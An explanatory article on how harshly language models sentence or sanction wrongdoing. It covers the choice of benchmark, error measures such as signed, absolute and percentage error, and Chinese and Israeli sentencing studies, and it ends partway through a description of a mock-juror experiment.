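# How harshly language models judge wrongdoing, and how their severity is measured

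## What counts as too harsh, and how it is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can recommend a sanction, or penalty, when given a written account of wrongdoing. The sanction might be a prison term, the removal of a post, a pupil's suspension or an employee's dismissal. Its severity is how heavy it is on a stated scale, such as months in prison or points of wrongness. Researchers in law, psychology and computer science compare the sanctions that models choose with those of people, courts and legal codes. Whether a model seems harsh or mild depends a good deal on what they compare it with and how they do the calculations.

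One case shows why it is hard to say what counts as too harsh. In *Putting Desert in Its Place*, Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013) discuss Joe, a man just convicted of armed robbery. Someone who thinks punishment should match blame might give Joe seven years, if they would give a murderer twelve and a burglar two. The legal theorist Andrew von Hirsch, whom they cite, suggested two to three years for a first armed robbery. A judge who cares only about preventing crime might hold Joe longer if he is a career criminal, or for much less time if he followed others into the crime and now regrets it.

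Suppose a language model reads the same facts and answers five years. That is at least two years harsher than von Hirsch's answer and two years milder than that of the believer in matching blame. The crime-preventing judge would need to know more about Joe before calling it harsh or mild. "Too harsh" therefore has meaning only relative to a benchmark, the sanction with which the model's is compared. Punitiveness is a general tendency to choose heavier sanctions than the benchmark for the same cases.

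The choice of standard also matters in real experiments. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges and a group of students had decided in an earlier experiment. A sympathetic portrait of the defendant, which is legally irrelevant, influenced the judges but not the students or GPT-4o. A researcher would mark GPT-4o down for ignoring the portrait if the standard were experienced judges, but would mark the judges down if it were the law.

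### Why one model gives several answers

A language model learns from a large body of text to estimate what text is likely to come next. Developers then train it further so that its continuations read as useful answers. When someone asks it for a prison term, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The pick is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. Unlikely words turn up more often at a high temperature, and at zero the software always picks the most likely option. Answers to the same question can still differ at zero, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware sometimes change which of two almost equally likely words ranks first.

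An answer of 36 months is thus one draw from a range of possible answers. Researchers usually ask the same question many times and average the answers. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) averaged ten runs per question for most models. Variation in the sanction for the same case is noise, whether between runs of a model or between human judges. Ten runs can't replace ten people, however, because all the runs come from the same trained program and may cluster tightly around an answer that few people would give.

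### Four benchmarks and their faults

Many studies compare models with lay people, usually volunteers who fill in a survey online. The reason is partly democratic, since criminal law is supposed to have some connection with what the community thinks people deserve. But people in a community seldom agree on one answer. When Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein asked participants to choose a punishment for the death of a baby in a car, about 95% of the answers ranged from two weeks in prison to the death penalty. When answers vary this much, very few people may hold a view close to the average.

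Lay judgments also change when people talk to each other. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes an experiment in which about 3,000 people judged injury cases privately and then in groups of six. In a case about a man who nearly drowned on a defective yacht, the median individual wanted the builder to pay $450,000 as punishment, and the median group wanted $1 million. On a bounded scale of punishment, groups were harsher than their median member when members already favoured heavy punishment, and more lenient when members favoured little, as in the case of a shopper who fell when an escalator stopped. A model that matched the individuals would therefore seem lenient compared with the groups in the yacht case and harsh compared with them in the escalator case.

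The second benchmark is the judgment of professionals, such as judges, content moderators, head teachers and managers. They know the rules and have seen many ordinary cases. But they are scarce and busy, so samples are small, and they know that their decisions in a simulated case have no real consequences. Irrelevant factors can also influence them despite their expertise, as the judges' response to a sympathetic defendant shows.

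Without recruiting anyone, researchers can compare a model's judgments with court records, which contain thousands of sanctions that real offenders had to serve. But a model that matches these records also reproduces any errors or biases in them. Earlier research found that Chinese courts punish defendants with rural household registration more heavily than those with urban registration. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) found that where registration affected models' judgments, they too tended to be harsher on rural defendants.

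The record can be erratic as well as unjust. *Punitive Damages How Juries Decide*, a book on experiments with more than 600 mock juries, opens with two identical lawsuits against the carmaker BMW in Alabama. The same judge heard both in the same court, but one jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded nothing. It is hard to see what answer from a model would be "right" for both.

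The last standard is the law's own limits, such as the minimum and maximum terms in a criminal code. These have authority that a survey lacks, and they can show when an answer is extreme. In the BMW case that produced the $4 million verdict, the US Supreme Court eventually found the award grossly excessive, partly because the highest civil penalty for comparable misconduct was about $2,000. But legal ranges are often too wide to be much use in everyday cases. If a statute allows three to ten years, a model that gives every defendant ten years is still within the range.

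Legal rules can also differ from public opinion, so an answer can be harsh by one standard and mild by the other. In *Justice, Liability, and Blame*, Robinson and Darley compared lay intuitions with American criminal codes in eighteen studies. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein summarise two of the differences. Participants on average wanted to punish people for failing to act even where the law gave them no duty to, but they did not want to treat a deliberate accomplice as fully equal to the main offender. A model that followed the code would seem lenient to these people in the first situation and severe in the second.

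None of the four standards is the true one. A sensible study names the standard it uses and gives a reason for choosing it. The best studies use two, because if a model's judgments differ from both lay people's and the law's, the difference is harder to attribute to the choice of standard.

### Agreeing on the order but not on the amount

Even with a benchmark, "harsher" can mean different things. A model may rank offences in a different order from people, judge them too severely or too leniently overall (level), or leave wider or narrower gaps between minor and serious wrongs than people do (spread). Severity calibration is how well a model matches the benchmark in order, level and spread. The reason for separating these three comes from research on people that predates language models.

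The best-known example concerns punitive damages, which a civil court orders a wrongdoer to pay as punishment, on top of compensation. In *Assessing Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) investigated why these awards are so unpredictable. They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and gave each of them ten vignettes, short written cases in which researchers change one detail at a time. In every vignette, a customer sued a firm over an injury. The researchers created 28 versions by varying the size of the firm and, in some vignettes, the harm to the customer. Participants were to assume that the customer had already received $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the firm's behaviour was, and another rated how much the firm should be punished, both from 0 to 6. A third group chose the amount of punitive damages in dollars.

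The researchers then simulated juries by computer. For each of the 28 cases, they drew twelve answers at random and treated the median as the jury's verdict. They drew a second, independent set of juries and measured how well one set of verdicts predicted the other, using a correlation, which is 1 when two lists rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.87 for outrage, 0.89 for punishment, and only 0.42 for dollar awards. In one case, against a large firm that had caused serious harm, the median award was $2 million, but 95% of the simulated juries gave between $500,000 and $15 million.

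So people who agreed about how bad the conduct was, and even about how much punishment it called for, could not agree on a dollar amount. Sunstein later attributed this to "scaling without a modulus". A modulus is a reference point that gives the numbers on a scale their meaning. If people rate the brightness of lights on a scale with no upper limit and no reference light, one person may rate a light 50 and another may rate the same light 500, even if they see it the same way. Dollars have this problem, and the 1997 article notes that the length of a prison sentence is likewise one of the scales on which people can express outrage. If a model gives a sentence of 40 months and a person gives 20, the gap may reflect different judgments of the crime, or only different uses of the scale.

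Two smaller findings from the same experiment matter when comparing models with people. Women and men ranked the cases almost identically (the correlation was 0.974), but women were on average about half a point more outraged and a third of a point more punitive, so the make-up of a human sample can shift the benchmark. People who saw only one case tended to place it near the middle of the scale, and they drew sharper distinctions once they had other cases to compare. Many experiments show a model one case per conversation. If the human participants saw a whole booklet, some of the difference in spread between their ratings and the model's may come from the set-up rather than the model.

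People also largely agree on how to rank crimes. *Intuitions of Justice* (Robinson and Darley, 2007) argues that judgments about serious wrongdoing are mostly intuitive, finely graded and widely shared. *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* (Jones, Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) describes an experiment in which people ranked 24 crimes by the punishment deserved, from taking two pies away from an all-you-can-eat buffet to the kidnap, rape and murder of a child. Their agreement was 0.95 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. People comparing the brightness of groups of spots reach about the same figure, while economists ranking the top twenty journals in their own field reached 0.095.

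Jones and colleagues explain how this fits with the wide variation in sentences. Each society first sets the punishment for its worst offender, which might be death, life in prison or fifteen years, and then assigns lesser sentences to everyone else in order of blame. If the top punishment changes, the others change with it, even though nobody has changed their mind about which crime is worse. Individuals seem to differ in a similar way. *Disagreements about Justice (2013)* notes that some people prefer harsher punishment for all crimes and others milder, which obscures their agreement on relative blame.

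There are reasons not to make too much of the ranking result. *A Core of Agreement (2010)*, a critical reply to this research, quotes the researchers as saying that they based the 24 scenarios only on principles they already knew to command near unanimity, which makes the high agreement less surprising. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein also found that the ranking changes when people learn more about the offender. They paired the theft of a drill with the theft of a microwave oven. When the vignettes described only the crimes, 25% of participants thought the drill thief deserved more punishment. When the drill thief had served time for a similar theft, 81% did. Rankings within pairs of homicides barely changed.

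This makes ranking a fairly easy test for models, at least for familiar crimes. A model passes if it ranks murder above shoplifting, but the sentences it gives for both may still be wrong by years.

### The measures of error, worked through

Suppose courts sentenced three offenders to 6, 24 and 60 months, and a model reading the same files gave them 18, 30 and 48. The first four columns below are in months.

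| Case | Courts | Model | Signed error | Absolute error (months) | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 6 | 18 | +12 | 12 | 200% |
| Middling | 24 | 30 | +6 | 6 | 25% |
| Serious | 60 | 48 | −12 | 12 | 20% |
| Mean | 30 | 32 | +2 | 10 | about 82% |

The signed error is the model's sanction minus the benchmark, so a positive number means the model is harsher and a negative one means it is milder. The average over the three cases is +2 months, so the model is very slightly harsh on this measure. The absolute error is the size of the gap regardless of direction, and its mean is 10 months. The mean absolute percentage error divides each absolute error by the benchmark before averaging. It is about 82% here, mostly because the model's extra twelve months in the first case triple the benchmark sanction.

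Rank correlation compares the positions of items in two lists and ignores the amounts. It is 1 when the lists are in the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Here it is 1 because the model and the courts rank the offenders in the same order, from most deserving of punishment to least.

The regression slope describes the spread of the model's sentences relative to the courts'. It is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through a plot of the model's sentences against the courts', and it gives the number of months the model adds for each extra month the courts give. The calculation starts with each sentence's distance from the average for its group, which is −24, −6 and +30 for the courts and −14, −2 and +16 for the model. Multiplying these distances in pairs and adding the products gives 828. Dividing that by 1,512, the sum of the squares of the courts' distances,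 gives a slope of about 0.55, so the model's sentences are spread roughly half as widely as the courts'. The line is approximately 15.6 + 0.55 × the courts' sentence, and the two sentences are equal at about 34 months. The model tends to be harsher than the courts below that point and milder above it, a pattern that the average difference of +2 does not show.

Other models could have the same perfect ranking and behave quite differently, as these invented ones do.

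| Model's answers (courts: 6, 24, 60) | Rank correlation | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error | Mean percentage error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 30, 48 | 1 | +2 | 10 | 82% | 0.55 |
| 8, 26, 62 | 1 | +2 | 2 | 15% | 1 |
| 12, 48, 120 | 1 | +30 | 30 | 100% | 2 |

The model in the middle row adds two months to every sentence. It has the same signed error as the first model but is far closer to the courts. The model in the last row doubles every sentence, which raises the overall level and widens the gaps between sentences.

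The percentage error gives great weight to minor cases and is undefined when the benchmark is zero. Because a sentence cannot fall below zero, a model can be too mild by at most 100% but too harsh by any amount. An average above 100% therefore shows that some sentences were much too heavy, but not that most were, or that the model imposed more months in total than the benchmark. Hu and colleagues report an average of 219% and conclude that models are generally harsher than the courts, but an unsigned average cannot support that conclusion.

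The slope is also sensitive to noise in the benchmark. If two burglars did exactly the same thing and received 12 and 36 months from different judges, a model that gives both 24 months has a mean signed error of zero, a mean absolute error of 12 months and a slope of zero. The slope makes the model look indifferent to seriousness, although the two crimes were equally serious and no single answer for both could have brought the mean absolute error below 12. When the benchmark is one past decision per case, even a good model's sentences can be expected to vary somewhat less than the benchmark's. Averaging several judges' answers for each case reduces the problem.

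### Order, level and spread in models

Language models, like people, can agree on the order of ratings but differ on the amounts. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026), a study unrelated to punishment, asked three models to rate, on seven-point scales, how competent or likeable a speaker seemed who gave a price as "$500" or as "about $500". The listener was an insurance agent in some versions and a friend in others. All three models reproduced the direction of every effect that an earlier experiment had found in people. With plain instructions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rank correlation with the human ratings, 0.91, but also the largest typical error, about 1.3 points against roughly 0.8 for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. A study that reported only correlations would have ranked Gemini first and missed that it exaggerated the effects.

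A closer relative of sanctioning is the rating of hateful comments. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used a method from educational testing, the Rasch model, that estimates a rater's strictness separately from the thing rated. For each comment, question and rater, it takes the odds of choosing one answer over the next milder one and writes their logarithm as

log odds = θ − δ − α − τ

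where θ is how hateful the comment is, δ how demanding the question, α how high the rater's bar is, and τ how hard it is to step up to that answer. They fitted it to the ratings of nine models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The order of the comments on the models' scale closely matched the order on the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.916. The spacing did not match at the top. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models needed a good deal more before they would agree. Readers of the paper should note that Sachdeva and Boudol call α "severity", and that a high value means a rater who is slower to find hate, which is the reverse of the sense used here.

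The same model can use a wider range than people on one scale and a narrower range on another. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy (2026)* reports an experiment in which people, GPT-4o and a Claude model evaluated a person who either relied on group statistics when judging individuals or treated everyone as equally likely. Claude rated the first more negatively than people did and the second more positively. The participants could then give the person part of a 30-cent sum. People used the whole range, whereas both models gave only 0 or 15 cents. Averaging across the two conditions might show little difference between Claude's ratings and people's, since the extra blame and the extra praise would partly cancel.

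*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language (2026)* distinguishes a shift in a model's threshold for condemning something from a shift in its ordering of values, and argues that the threshold is easier to correct. Knowing which one has shifted therefore helps in deciding how to correct the model. If a model's prison sentences are all a third too long, a fixed rule could in principle shorten them, but that rule would not correct a model that rates the wrong crimes as serious.

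### Harsh to everyone, or harsher to some

Punitiveness concerns how far a model's sanctions are from its benchmark, while disparity is a difference in sanctions between people whose conduct was the same. Suppose courts give both men and women 24 months for a certain theft. A model that gives everyone 30 months has a mean signed error of +6 months and no disparity. A second model gives men 30 months and women 18. If there are as many women as men, its mean signed error is zero, so it is perfectly calibrated by that measure even though it gives men a year more than women for the same act. Comparing mean absolute errors would also miss the disparity, because they are six months for both models and, within the second model, for both men and women. Detecting it requires comparing the signed errors for each group.

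Comparing a model's sentences with a benchmark does not reveal unfairness in the benchmark itself. If courts gave men 30 months and women 24 for the same theft, a model that copied them exactly would have no error on any measure, but would still give men six months more. To detect this disparity, researchers have to compare the model's sentences with each other instead of with the court record, using pairs of vignettes that are identical except for the defendant's sex.

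## Prison terms from models and from judges in China and Israel

Researchers in China and Israel have compared the prison terms chosen by language models with those chosen by judges, and their results seem to conflict. In China, Hu and colleagues found that models' sentences differed from the courts' by more than five years on average, and concluded that the models were several times harsher. A pilot study at the University of Haifa in Israel found that models' sentences closely matched real ones in severity. A second Haifa study found that models came closer to the average sentence chosen by 123 retired judges than the judges themselves did.

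The Chinese and Israeli findings may conflict less than they seem to. The Chinese averages and the comparison with the retired judges both show how far off the models' prison terms were, but not whether they were too long or too short. The two countries' studies also covered different crimes and used different prompts and models.

### One changed fact at a time

Hu and colleagues built a dataset called JudiFair to test whether facts that should make no difference change the prison term a model gives. They took 1,100 judgments from a collection of 15,919 Chinese judgments in which more than 40 legal experts had marked the facts of each case and the sentences that state them. They listed 65 kinds of fact, including the defendant's sex, the victim's religion, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online. Each kind has at least two possible values, for a total of 161.

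The researchers wrote one version of each judgment for each value, which gives 1,100 × 161 = 177,100 case descriptions. Only one sentence changes between versions. For instance, one version might state that the defendant has no savings, and another that the defendant has a million yuan. Some of these facts matter legally for certain crimes. A defendant's occupation is relevant to a charge of taking bribes, for example, because the offence requires the person to hold an official post. The researchers left such crimes out when they tested that fact.

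Sixteen models released between January 2024 and January 2025, most of them small or medium-sized, were given the cases. The prompt told the model to act as a judge who knows Chinese law and to answer with a crime, a verdict and a number of months, without explanation. The main results come from 15 of the models at temperature zero, the least random setting.

### What an average error of 219% can hide

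Across these 15 models, the mean absolute error was 64.9 months and the mean absolute percentage error was 219%. The models varied a good deal, as this selection shows.

| Model | Mean gap from the court (months) | Mean percentage error | Judgments where changing a fact changed the answer | Facts with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 46 | 122% | 55% | 22 |
| Phi 4 | 48 | 143% | 17% | 39 |
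| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | 57 | 219% | 10% | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61 | 143% | 17% | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80 | 215% | 12% | 25 |
| LFM 40B | 111 | 555% | 59% | 12 |

Hu and colleagues read the 219% as evidence that the models' decisions are "in general multiple times harsher" than the real sentences. Some of the models' sentences must have been far longer than the real ones, because a model's sentence can fall short of the real one by at most 100%.

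A few large errors can produce a high average error. Suppose a model matches the court's sentence exactly in nine cases, but in a tenth gives 22.9 months where the court gave one month. The error in the tenth case is 2,190%, so the average over all ten is 219%.

That model would be wrong by only about two months on average, so it cannot account for the 65-month figure. But another invented model reproduces both averages and is much milder than the courts. Suppose the court gave 130 months in nine cases and one month in the tenth, while the model gives 60 months in the first nine and 18 months in the tenth. The average gap is 65 months and the average percentage error is 218%. The mean signed error is −61 months, so the model's sentences are on average more than five years shorter than the court's.

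The average gap of 65 months between the models' sentences and the courts' suggests that the models were harsher than the courts in many of the less serious cases. A model that was never harsher than the courts could not miss by more than the court's whole sentence in any case, so its average gap could not exceed the courts' average sentence. If the average sentence in the 1,100 judgments was below 65 months, the models must have been too harsh in a fair number of cases. This seems likely, because Hu and colleagues describe sentence lengths as skewed, with a long tail of heavy terms, and took logarithms of them for that reason. Only signed errors could show whether the models imposed more prison time overall, and how much more, but the overall results and the tests of whether accuracy differs between groups of defendants use absolute errors.

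How the models compare also depends on the measure. Gemini Flash 1.5 8B was closer to the courts' sentences than Llama 3.1 8B when measured in months, but its percentage error was much larger, which suggests that more of its mistakes were in cases with short sentences. LFM 40B alone raises the mean percentage error considerably; the mean for the other 14 models is 194%.

### A prompt that may favour long sentences

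Some of the harshness may come from the instructions that Hu and colleagues gave the models. One rule told them to treat any sentencing factor the description did not mention, such as surrender or remorse, as absent. This keeps a model from making up mitigating factors, but the real judge had the whole file. If the court shortened a sentence for a reason missing from the description, a model following the rule could not do the same, and its sentence would look harsh by comparison.

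The prompt also included an example of the required format, which gave a sentence of 180 months for intentional homicide. Another rule in the prompt gave that length, fifteen years, as the maximum fixed term for a single crime. The only other length mentioned was the 25-year limit for several crimes together. If a model, like the people choosing punitive damages, needs a reference point to use an open-ended scale, the only ones in the prompt were very heavy sentences.

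Hu and colleagues did not compare different examples, so nobody knows how much this one affected the sentences. Running the same cases again with a different example, such as six months for theft, would be an easy way to find out. If the sentences became much shorter, the prompt would account for much of the apparent harshness.

### The retired judges in Israel

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), which Gazal (2026) presented at a lecture in May, avoids one of these problems by using fictional cases. The researchers compared the sentences that 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two cases, one of rape and one of violence. They prompted the models with the task alone, with worked examples added, and with instructions to reason step by step.

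The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. The researchers also tested accuracy. Nobody knows the correct sentence for a fictional crime, so they used the judges' mean as the benchmark. All the models deviated less from that mean than the judges did, and the researchers concluded that, with suitable prompts, models can sentence more accurately than judges.

A model can pass this test and still be considerably too harsh. Suppose three judges give 24, 48 and 84 months for the same assault. Their mean is 52 months, and their sentences differ from it by 28, 4 and 32 months, or about 21 on average. A model that always answers 66 months is only 14 months from the mean, so it beats the judges on this test, but every defendant would serve 27% longer than the judges' average. Any fixed answer from 31 to 73 months would also beat them, so a model could pass while being about 40% milder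 or 40% harsher than the judges' average.

This happens because the benchmark is the judges' own average. As a group, the judges are neither harsh nor mild by that standard, so their distance from it comes entirely from disagreement with each other. A model that gives nearly the same answer each time has little noise, and its distance comes mostly from being too high or too low overall. The more the judges disagree, the further a model can be from their average and still be closer to it than they are.

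The researchers defend the judges' mean as a minimal standard. They argue that models that do better than judges even by this standard are closer to "any plausible ground truth". This does not follow, as the example of the three judges shows. If the right sentence was 36 months, the judges were wrong by 12, 12 and 48 months, an average of 24, while the model was wrong by 30. In this example the judges are more accurate on average whenever the right sentence is below 45 months, so the model's advantage depends on the right sentence being near the judges' mean or above it.

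The finding about disparity is stronger. If two people commit the same assault and receive 24 and 84 months because they had different judges, the difference is hard to defend. A model that gave both 52 months would remove it. A consistent model that was too harsh would be easier to correct than judges who disagree, if someone had measured how harsh it was.

Two cases also leave most of a model's calibration untested, including whether it ranks thefts, frauds and assaults in the same order as judges do, and whether it leaves the right gap between minor and grave offences. A model could match the judges on a rape case and still give three times the usual sentence for shoplifting.

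### Real sentences in Israel

*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), the pilot study, used sentences from real court cases. It found that the models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts' and closely matched them in severity. The models also agreed with each other, and each was consistent when the researchers repeated a question. If the match in severity holds in larger samples, it is the best evidence from either country against a general tendency to over-sentence, because it compares how severe the sentences are as well as how they rank.

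The study is probably small, though. Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph (2024) posted its data file, *AI and Human Judges DATA 171024.csv*, in October 2024. The file is 4.4 kilobytes, enough for roughly a thousand short numbers, which would have to cover several models and repeated runs as well as the courts. The models are also old, dating from October 2024 or earlier, even though the article appeared in 2026.

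Even when a model's prison terms correlate strongly with judges' terms and are similar in length overall, they can still be too long where judges gave short terms and too short where judges gave long ones.

Other work from Haifa suggests that models do not always lean in the same direction when judging offenders. *AI in terrorism sentencing*, an earlier study of attempted murder cases in Israeli civilian and military courts, found that predictions were close to the actual sentences, although the models had trouble with case-specific details. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* compared Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 cases involving sexual, drug and violent offences. The models matched the human decision in 56% to 68% of cases and consistently leaned towards rehabilitation. If the only choice was whether to release the prisoner, that is not much better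 than the roughly 50% expected from random guessing.

*Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* found a difference in the opposite direction. Human experts and language models applied a standard guide for judging the risk of violence to invented cases, and the models gave consistently higher risk scores and often recommended closer management of the offender. Courts can use a high risk score to justify a longer sentence or to refuse release, although the score itself is not a sanction. A model might therefore recommend mild treatment when asked about parole but contribute to harsh treatment of the same person when asked how dangerous they are.

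### Why the results may differ

The simplest explanation is that the studies measured different things. The average error in China could be large even if the models' average sentence was about right, because an error counts the same whether the sentence is too long or too short. Applying the same measures to both sets of prison terms would show how much of the conflict remains.

The mix of crimes probably matters too. Rape and serious violence usually bring long sentences, so an error of one year is a small percentage of the total. JudiFair covers a wide range of crimes. If models tend to add a year or two in minor cases, where the court might give six months, this would account for most of the percentage error in China but barely affect the error in an Israeli rape case. That would also fit the guess that models were harshest in the less serious Chinese cases.

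Examples in the prompt are another possible explanation. Some of the prompts in the study of retired judges contained worked examples, and an example that pairs a crime with a normal sentence gives the model a local reference point for prison terms. Hu and colleagues gave only an example of the output format, because long sample cases cost more to process and can distract the model from the one fact that changes. This was sensible for measuring bias, but it is a poor way to find out how accurately a model can sentence when it has good information.

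The models' age is a less convincing explanation. Those in the Israeli pilot existed by October 2024, so they were no newer than many in the Chinese study, which included versions of Google's Gemini from that year. Size may matter more than age, since Hu and colleagues chose mostly small and medium-sized models to limit costs.

The two countries' laws also differ. Models may know one country's sentencing habits better than the other's, and the gap between the sentences a statute permits and those courts impose may vary by country. Neither study gave the same models comparable cases from both countries, so we cannot separate the effect of the legal system from the effects of the crimes and the prompts. I suspect that the prompts and the mix of crimes explain more than the country does, but the evidence for any ranking of these factors is weak.

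### Looking up the law before sentencing

Research on predicting prison terms in China gives a better idea of what models lack. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a man in Hunan province who obtained 50,000 yuan by pretending to own timber he offered for sale. The criminal code allows up to three years in prison for fraud involving a "large" amount, and three to ten years for a "huge" one. The code does not specify which category 50,000 yuan falls into, but a notice from the Hunan high court classes it as "huge". The court gave the man three years, the bottom of that range, because he had confessed, paid the money back and obtained the victim's forgiveness.

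A model without information about the Hunan threshold might treat the amount as merely large and give a sentence of two years. If it had the threshold but no information about the confession and the repayment, it might give five. Missing information can therefore make a model look lenient in one case and punitive in the next, even if it has no general tendency toward heavy or light punishment.

According to *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* (2025), Chinese judges are supposed to set a starting point in such cases, work out a baseline sentence from the circumstances, and then arrive at the final term. Hu and colleagues asked for the final term at once in their prompt. Chen and colleagues tested methods that let a model reason first or look things up. They sorted sentences into ten bands, such as six to nine months, and counted how often each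 method matched the court's band. These are some of their results for a test set of 1,698 cases.

| Method | Correct band |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, immediate answer | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, with retrieved legal material | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B, immediate answer | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B, immediate answer | 37% |
| Word-frequency classifier trained on past cases | 33% |
| RoBERTa, an older language model trained on past cases | 35% |

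Qwen3 is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the number after the hyphen is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training. The smallest model's score almost doubled when it used both reasoning and text retrieved from statutes, legal books, earlier cases and sentencing guidelines. The largest model scored higher still without the retrieved text, so size seems to have made at least as much difference as access to the law.

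The small model's immediate answers most closely match the conditions in the study of JudiFair, where most models were small or medium-sized and none could explain its answer or look anything up. Such models probably performed near their worst in that study. Its 65-month average is weak evidence of what a large model would do if given the relevant guidelines.

The word-frequency classifier only learns which words tend to go with which prison terms, yet it beat every Qwen3 model in the table except the largest. On a second set of cases it beat the largest too, by 42% to 38%. It had the advantage of training on tens of thousands of real prison terms, so it could learn what courts usually give. A general-purpose model may know that fraud is worse than petty theft without knowing the usual prison term for either.

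Victoria University of Wellington's *Could AI play a role in the justice system* (2022) describes a similar result from New Zealand, where a fairly simple model predicted sentences with an average error of just under 12 months. It associated the words "firearm" and "taxi" with longer sentences, and "career" and "Facebook" with shorter ones. The error cannot be compared directly with the 65 months in China, because the crimes and their usual sentences differ. But the result shows that a program can get fairly close to the courts' sentences by learning from their past decisions, even when some of the patterns it uses have no obvious legal meaning.

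A program can score well on accuracy by band by choosing the most common bands and neglecting the rest. One older method that Chen and colleagues tested put 34% of cases in the right band but scored only 14 out of 100 on a measure that gives each band equal weight. The largest Qwen3 model scored 27 on that measure and the word-frequency classifier 20, so the language model handled the less common sentences better. Neither measure distinguishes a sentence one band too high from one nine bands too high, or shows whether the errors were too harsh or too lenient.

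Chen and colleagues then trained the smallest Qwen3 model to decide when to search and which kind of source to consult. They rewarded the model for choosing the right band and, separately, for identifying the facts that should affect the sentence, such as the amount stolen or a confession. They added the second reward because a model can choose the right band for the wrong reasons. They report that the system improved accuracy on both sets of cases.

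*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) divided the work among several components, then removed them one at a time. Removing either the part that represented the defence or the part that played the judge increased the error in months, and removing the part that checked the legal reasoning with formal logic increased it most. The defence result is relevant to JudiFair because Hu and colleagues told their models to decide on the case "presented by the prosecutor". A model that reads only one side's account may miss reasons for a shorter sentence, although the increase in error does not by itself show that sentences became longer.

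*Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* points out that sentencing patterns change as new judgments accumulate, so a model trained on older cases gradually becomes less reliable unless it is updated. For example, if courts became more lenient towards fraud, a model that had matched their earlier sentences would start to look harsh even though it hadn't changed.

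### Accuracy and bias

Another drawback of learning from past sentences is that a model may also learn the courts' prejudices, which was the main concern of Hu and colleagues. At temperature zero, changing one supposedly irrelevant fact altered the sentence in 7.5% of judgments for the steadiest model, GLM 4 Flash, and in 59% for LFM 40B. At temperature 1 the range was 28% to 84%, but much of that increase is random variation, since the answers would often have changed even with the same facts.

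A change in the answer is a sign of bias only if it tends to go in the same direction. The researchers therefore compared the versions of each judgment and estimated the average effect of each fact. At the threshold they used, about ten of the 96 comparisons would appear significant by chance. Fourteen of the 15 models had clearly more than ten, and Microsoft's Phi 4 had 39.

Most of these effects were modest. GLM 4 gave defendants without savings sentences about 5% shorter than defendants with a million yuan, and Mistral NeMo gave them sentences about 12% shorter. GLM 4 also gave sentences about 7% longer when a high court heard the case than when a primary court did. The crime was identical in both versions, but higher courts usually handle more serious crimes, so the model may have learned to associate them with heavy sentences. In one strange and much larger effect, LFM 7B gave sentences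 about 40% shorter when the judge had no savings than when the judge had a million yuan.

Hu and colleagues found that the models' biases tended to resemble those known from real courts. Where sex made a difference, women generally received milder treatment, but GLM 4 Flash, Mistral NeMo and DeepSeek R1 32B gave women sentences roughly 6% to 8% longer than men's. This would add two or three months to a three-year term. That is unfair to the women concerned, but it is small compared with the models' average error of more than five years, which affects defendants of both sexes.

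The more accurate models were also more biased. Hu and colleagues suggest that as models learn the patterns in real judgments, they become better at predicting prison sentences and worse at ignoring irrelevant facts. If so, methods that bring models' sentences closer to those of the courts could make the models less fair, and developers would need to check for disparity each time they improved accuracy.

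The evidence for this trade-off is weaker than it sounds. Hu and colleagues counted the facts that had a statistically significant effect, and effects are harder to detect in a model whose answers are erratic. As they acknowledge, such a model can therefore appear less biased than it is. LFM 40B was the least accurate and most erratic model, and it had the fewest detectable biases. Across the 15 models, the correlation between the average gap in months and the number of biased facts is about −0.70. Without LFM 40B it is −0.42, which is too weak to rule out chance with only 14 models.

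## Guilty verdicts from models: mock jurors and an appeal

Researchers have asked language models for verdicts as well as prison terms. The obvious way to measure harshness in verdicts is to compare how often models and people convict on the same evidence. Researchers can also ask for an estimate of how likely the defendant is to be guilty, and the same models can seem harsh by one measure and lenient by the other.

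### A mock trial for sexual assault

In *LLMs as Jurors* (2025), Sun, Zappalà and colleagues repeated an experiment that Fraser and colleagues had run on human mock jurors in 2023. They gave an eight-page transcript of an invented sexual assault trial to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons step by step before answering. The transcript contained jury instructions, testimony, and opening and closing statements.

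Four details of the trial varied: the defendant's race (Black or White), his job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five), and the time between the alleged assault and the report (5, 20 or 35 years). This 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 design produced 24 versions. Each model judged every version 32 times, for a total of 2,304 responses across all models, each with a probability of guilt from 0 to 100 and a verdict.

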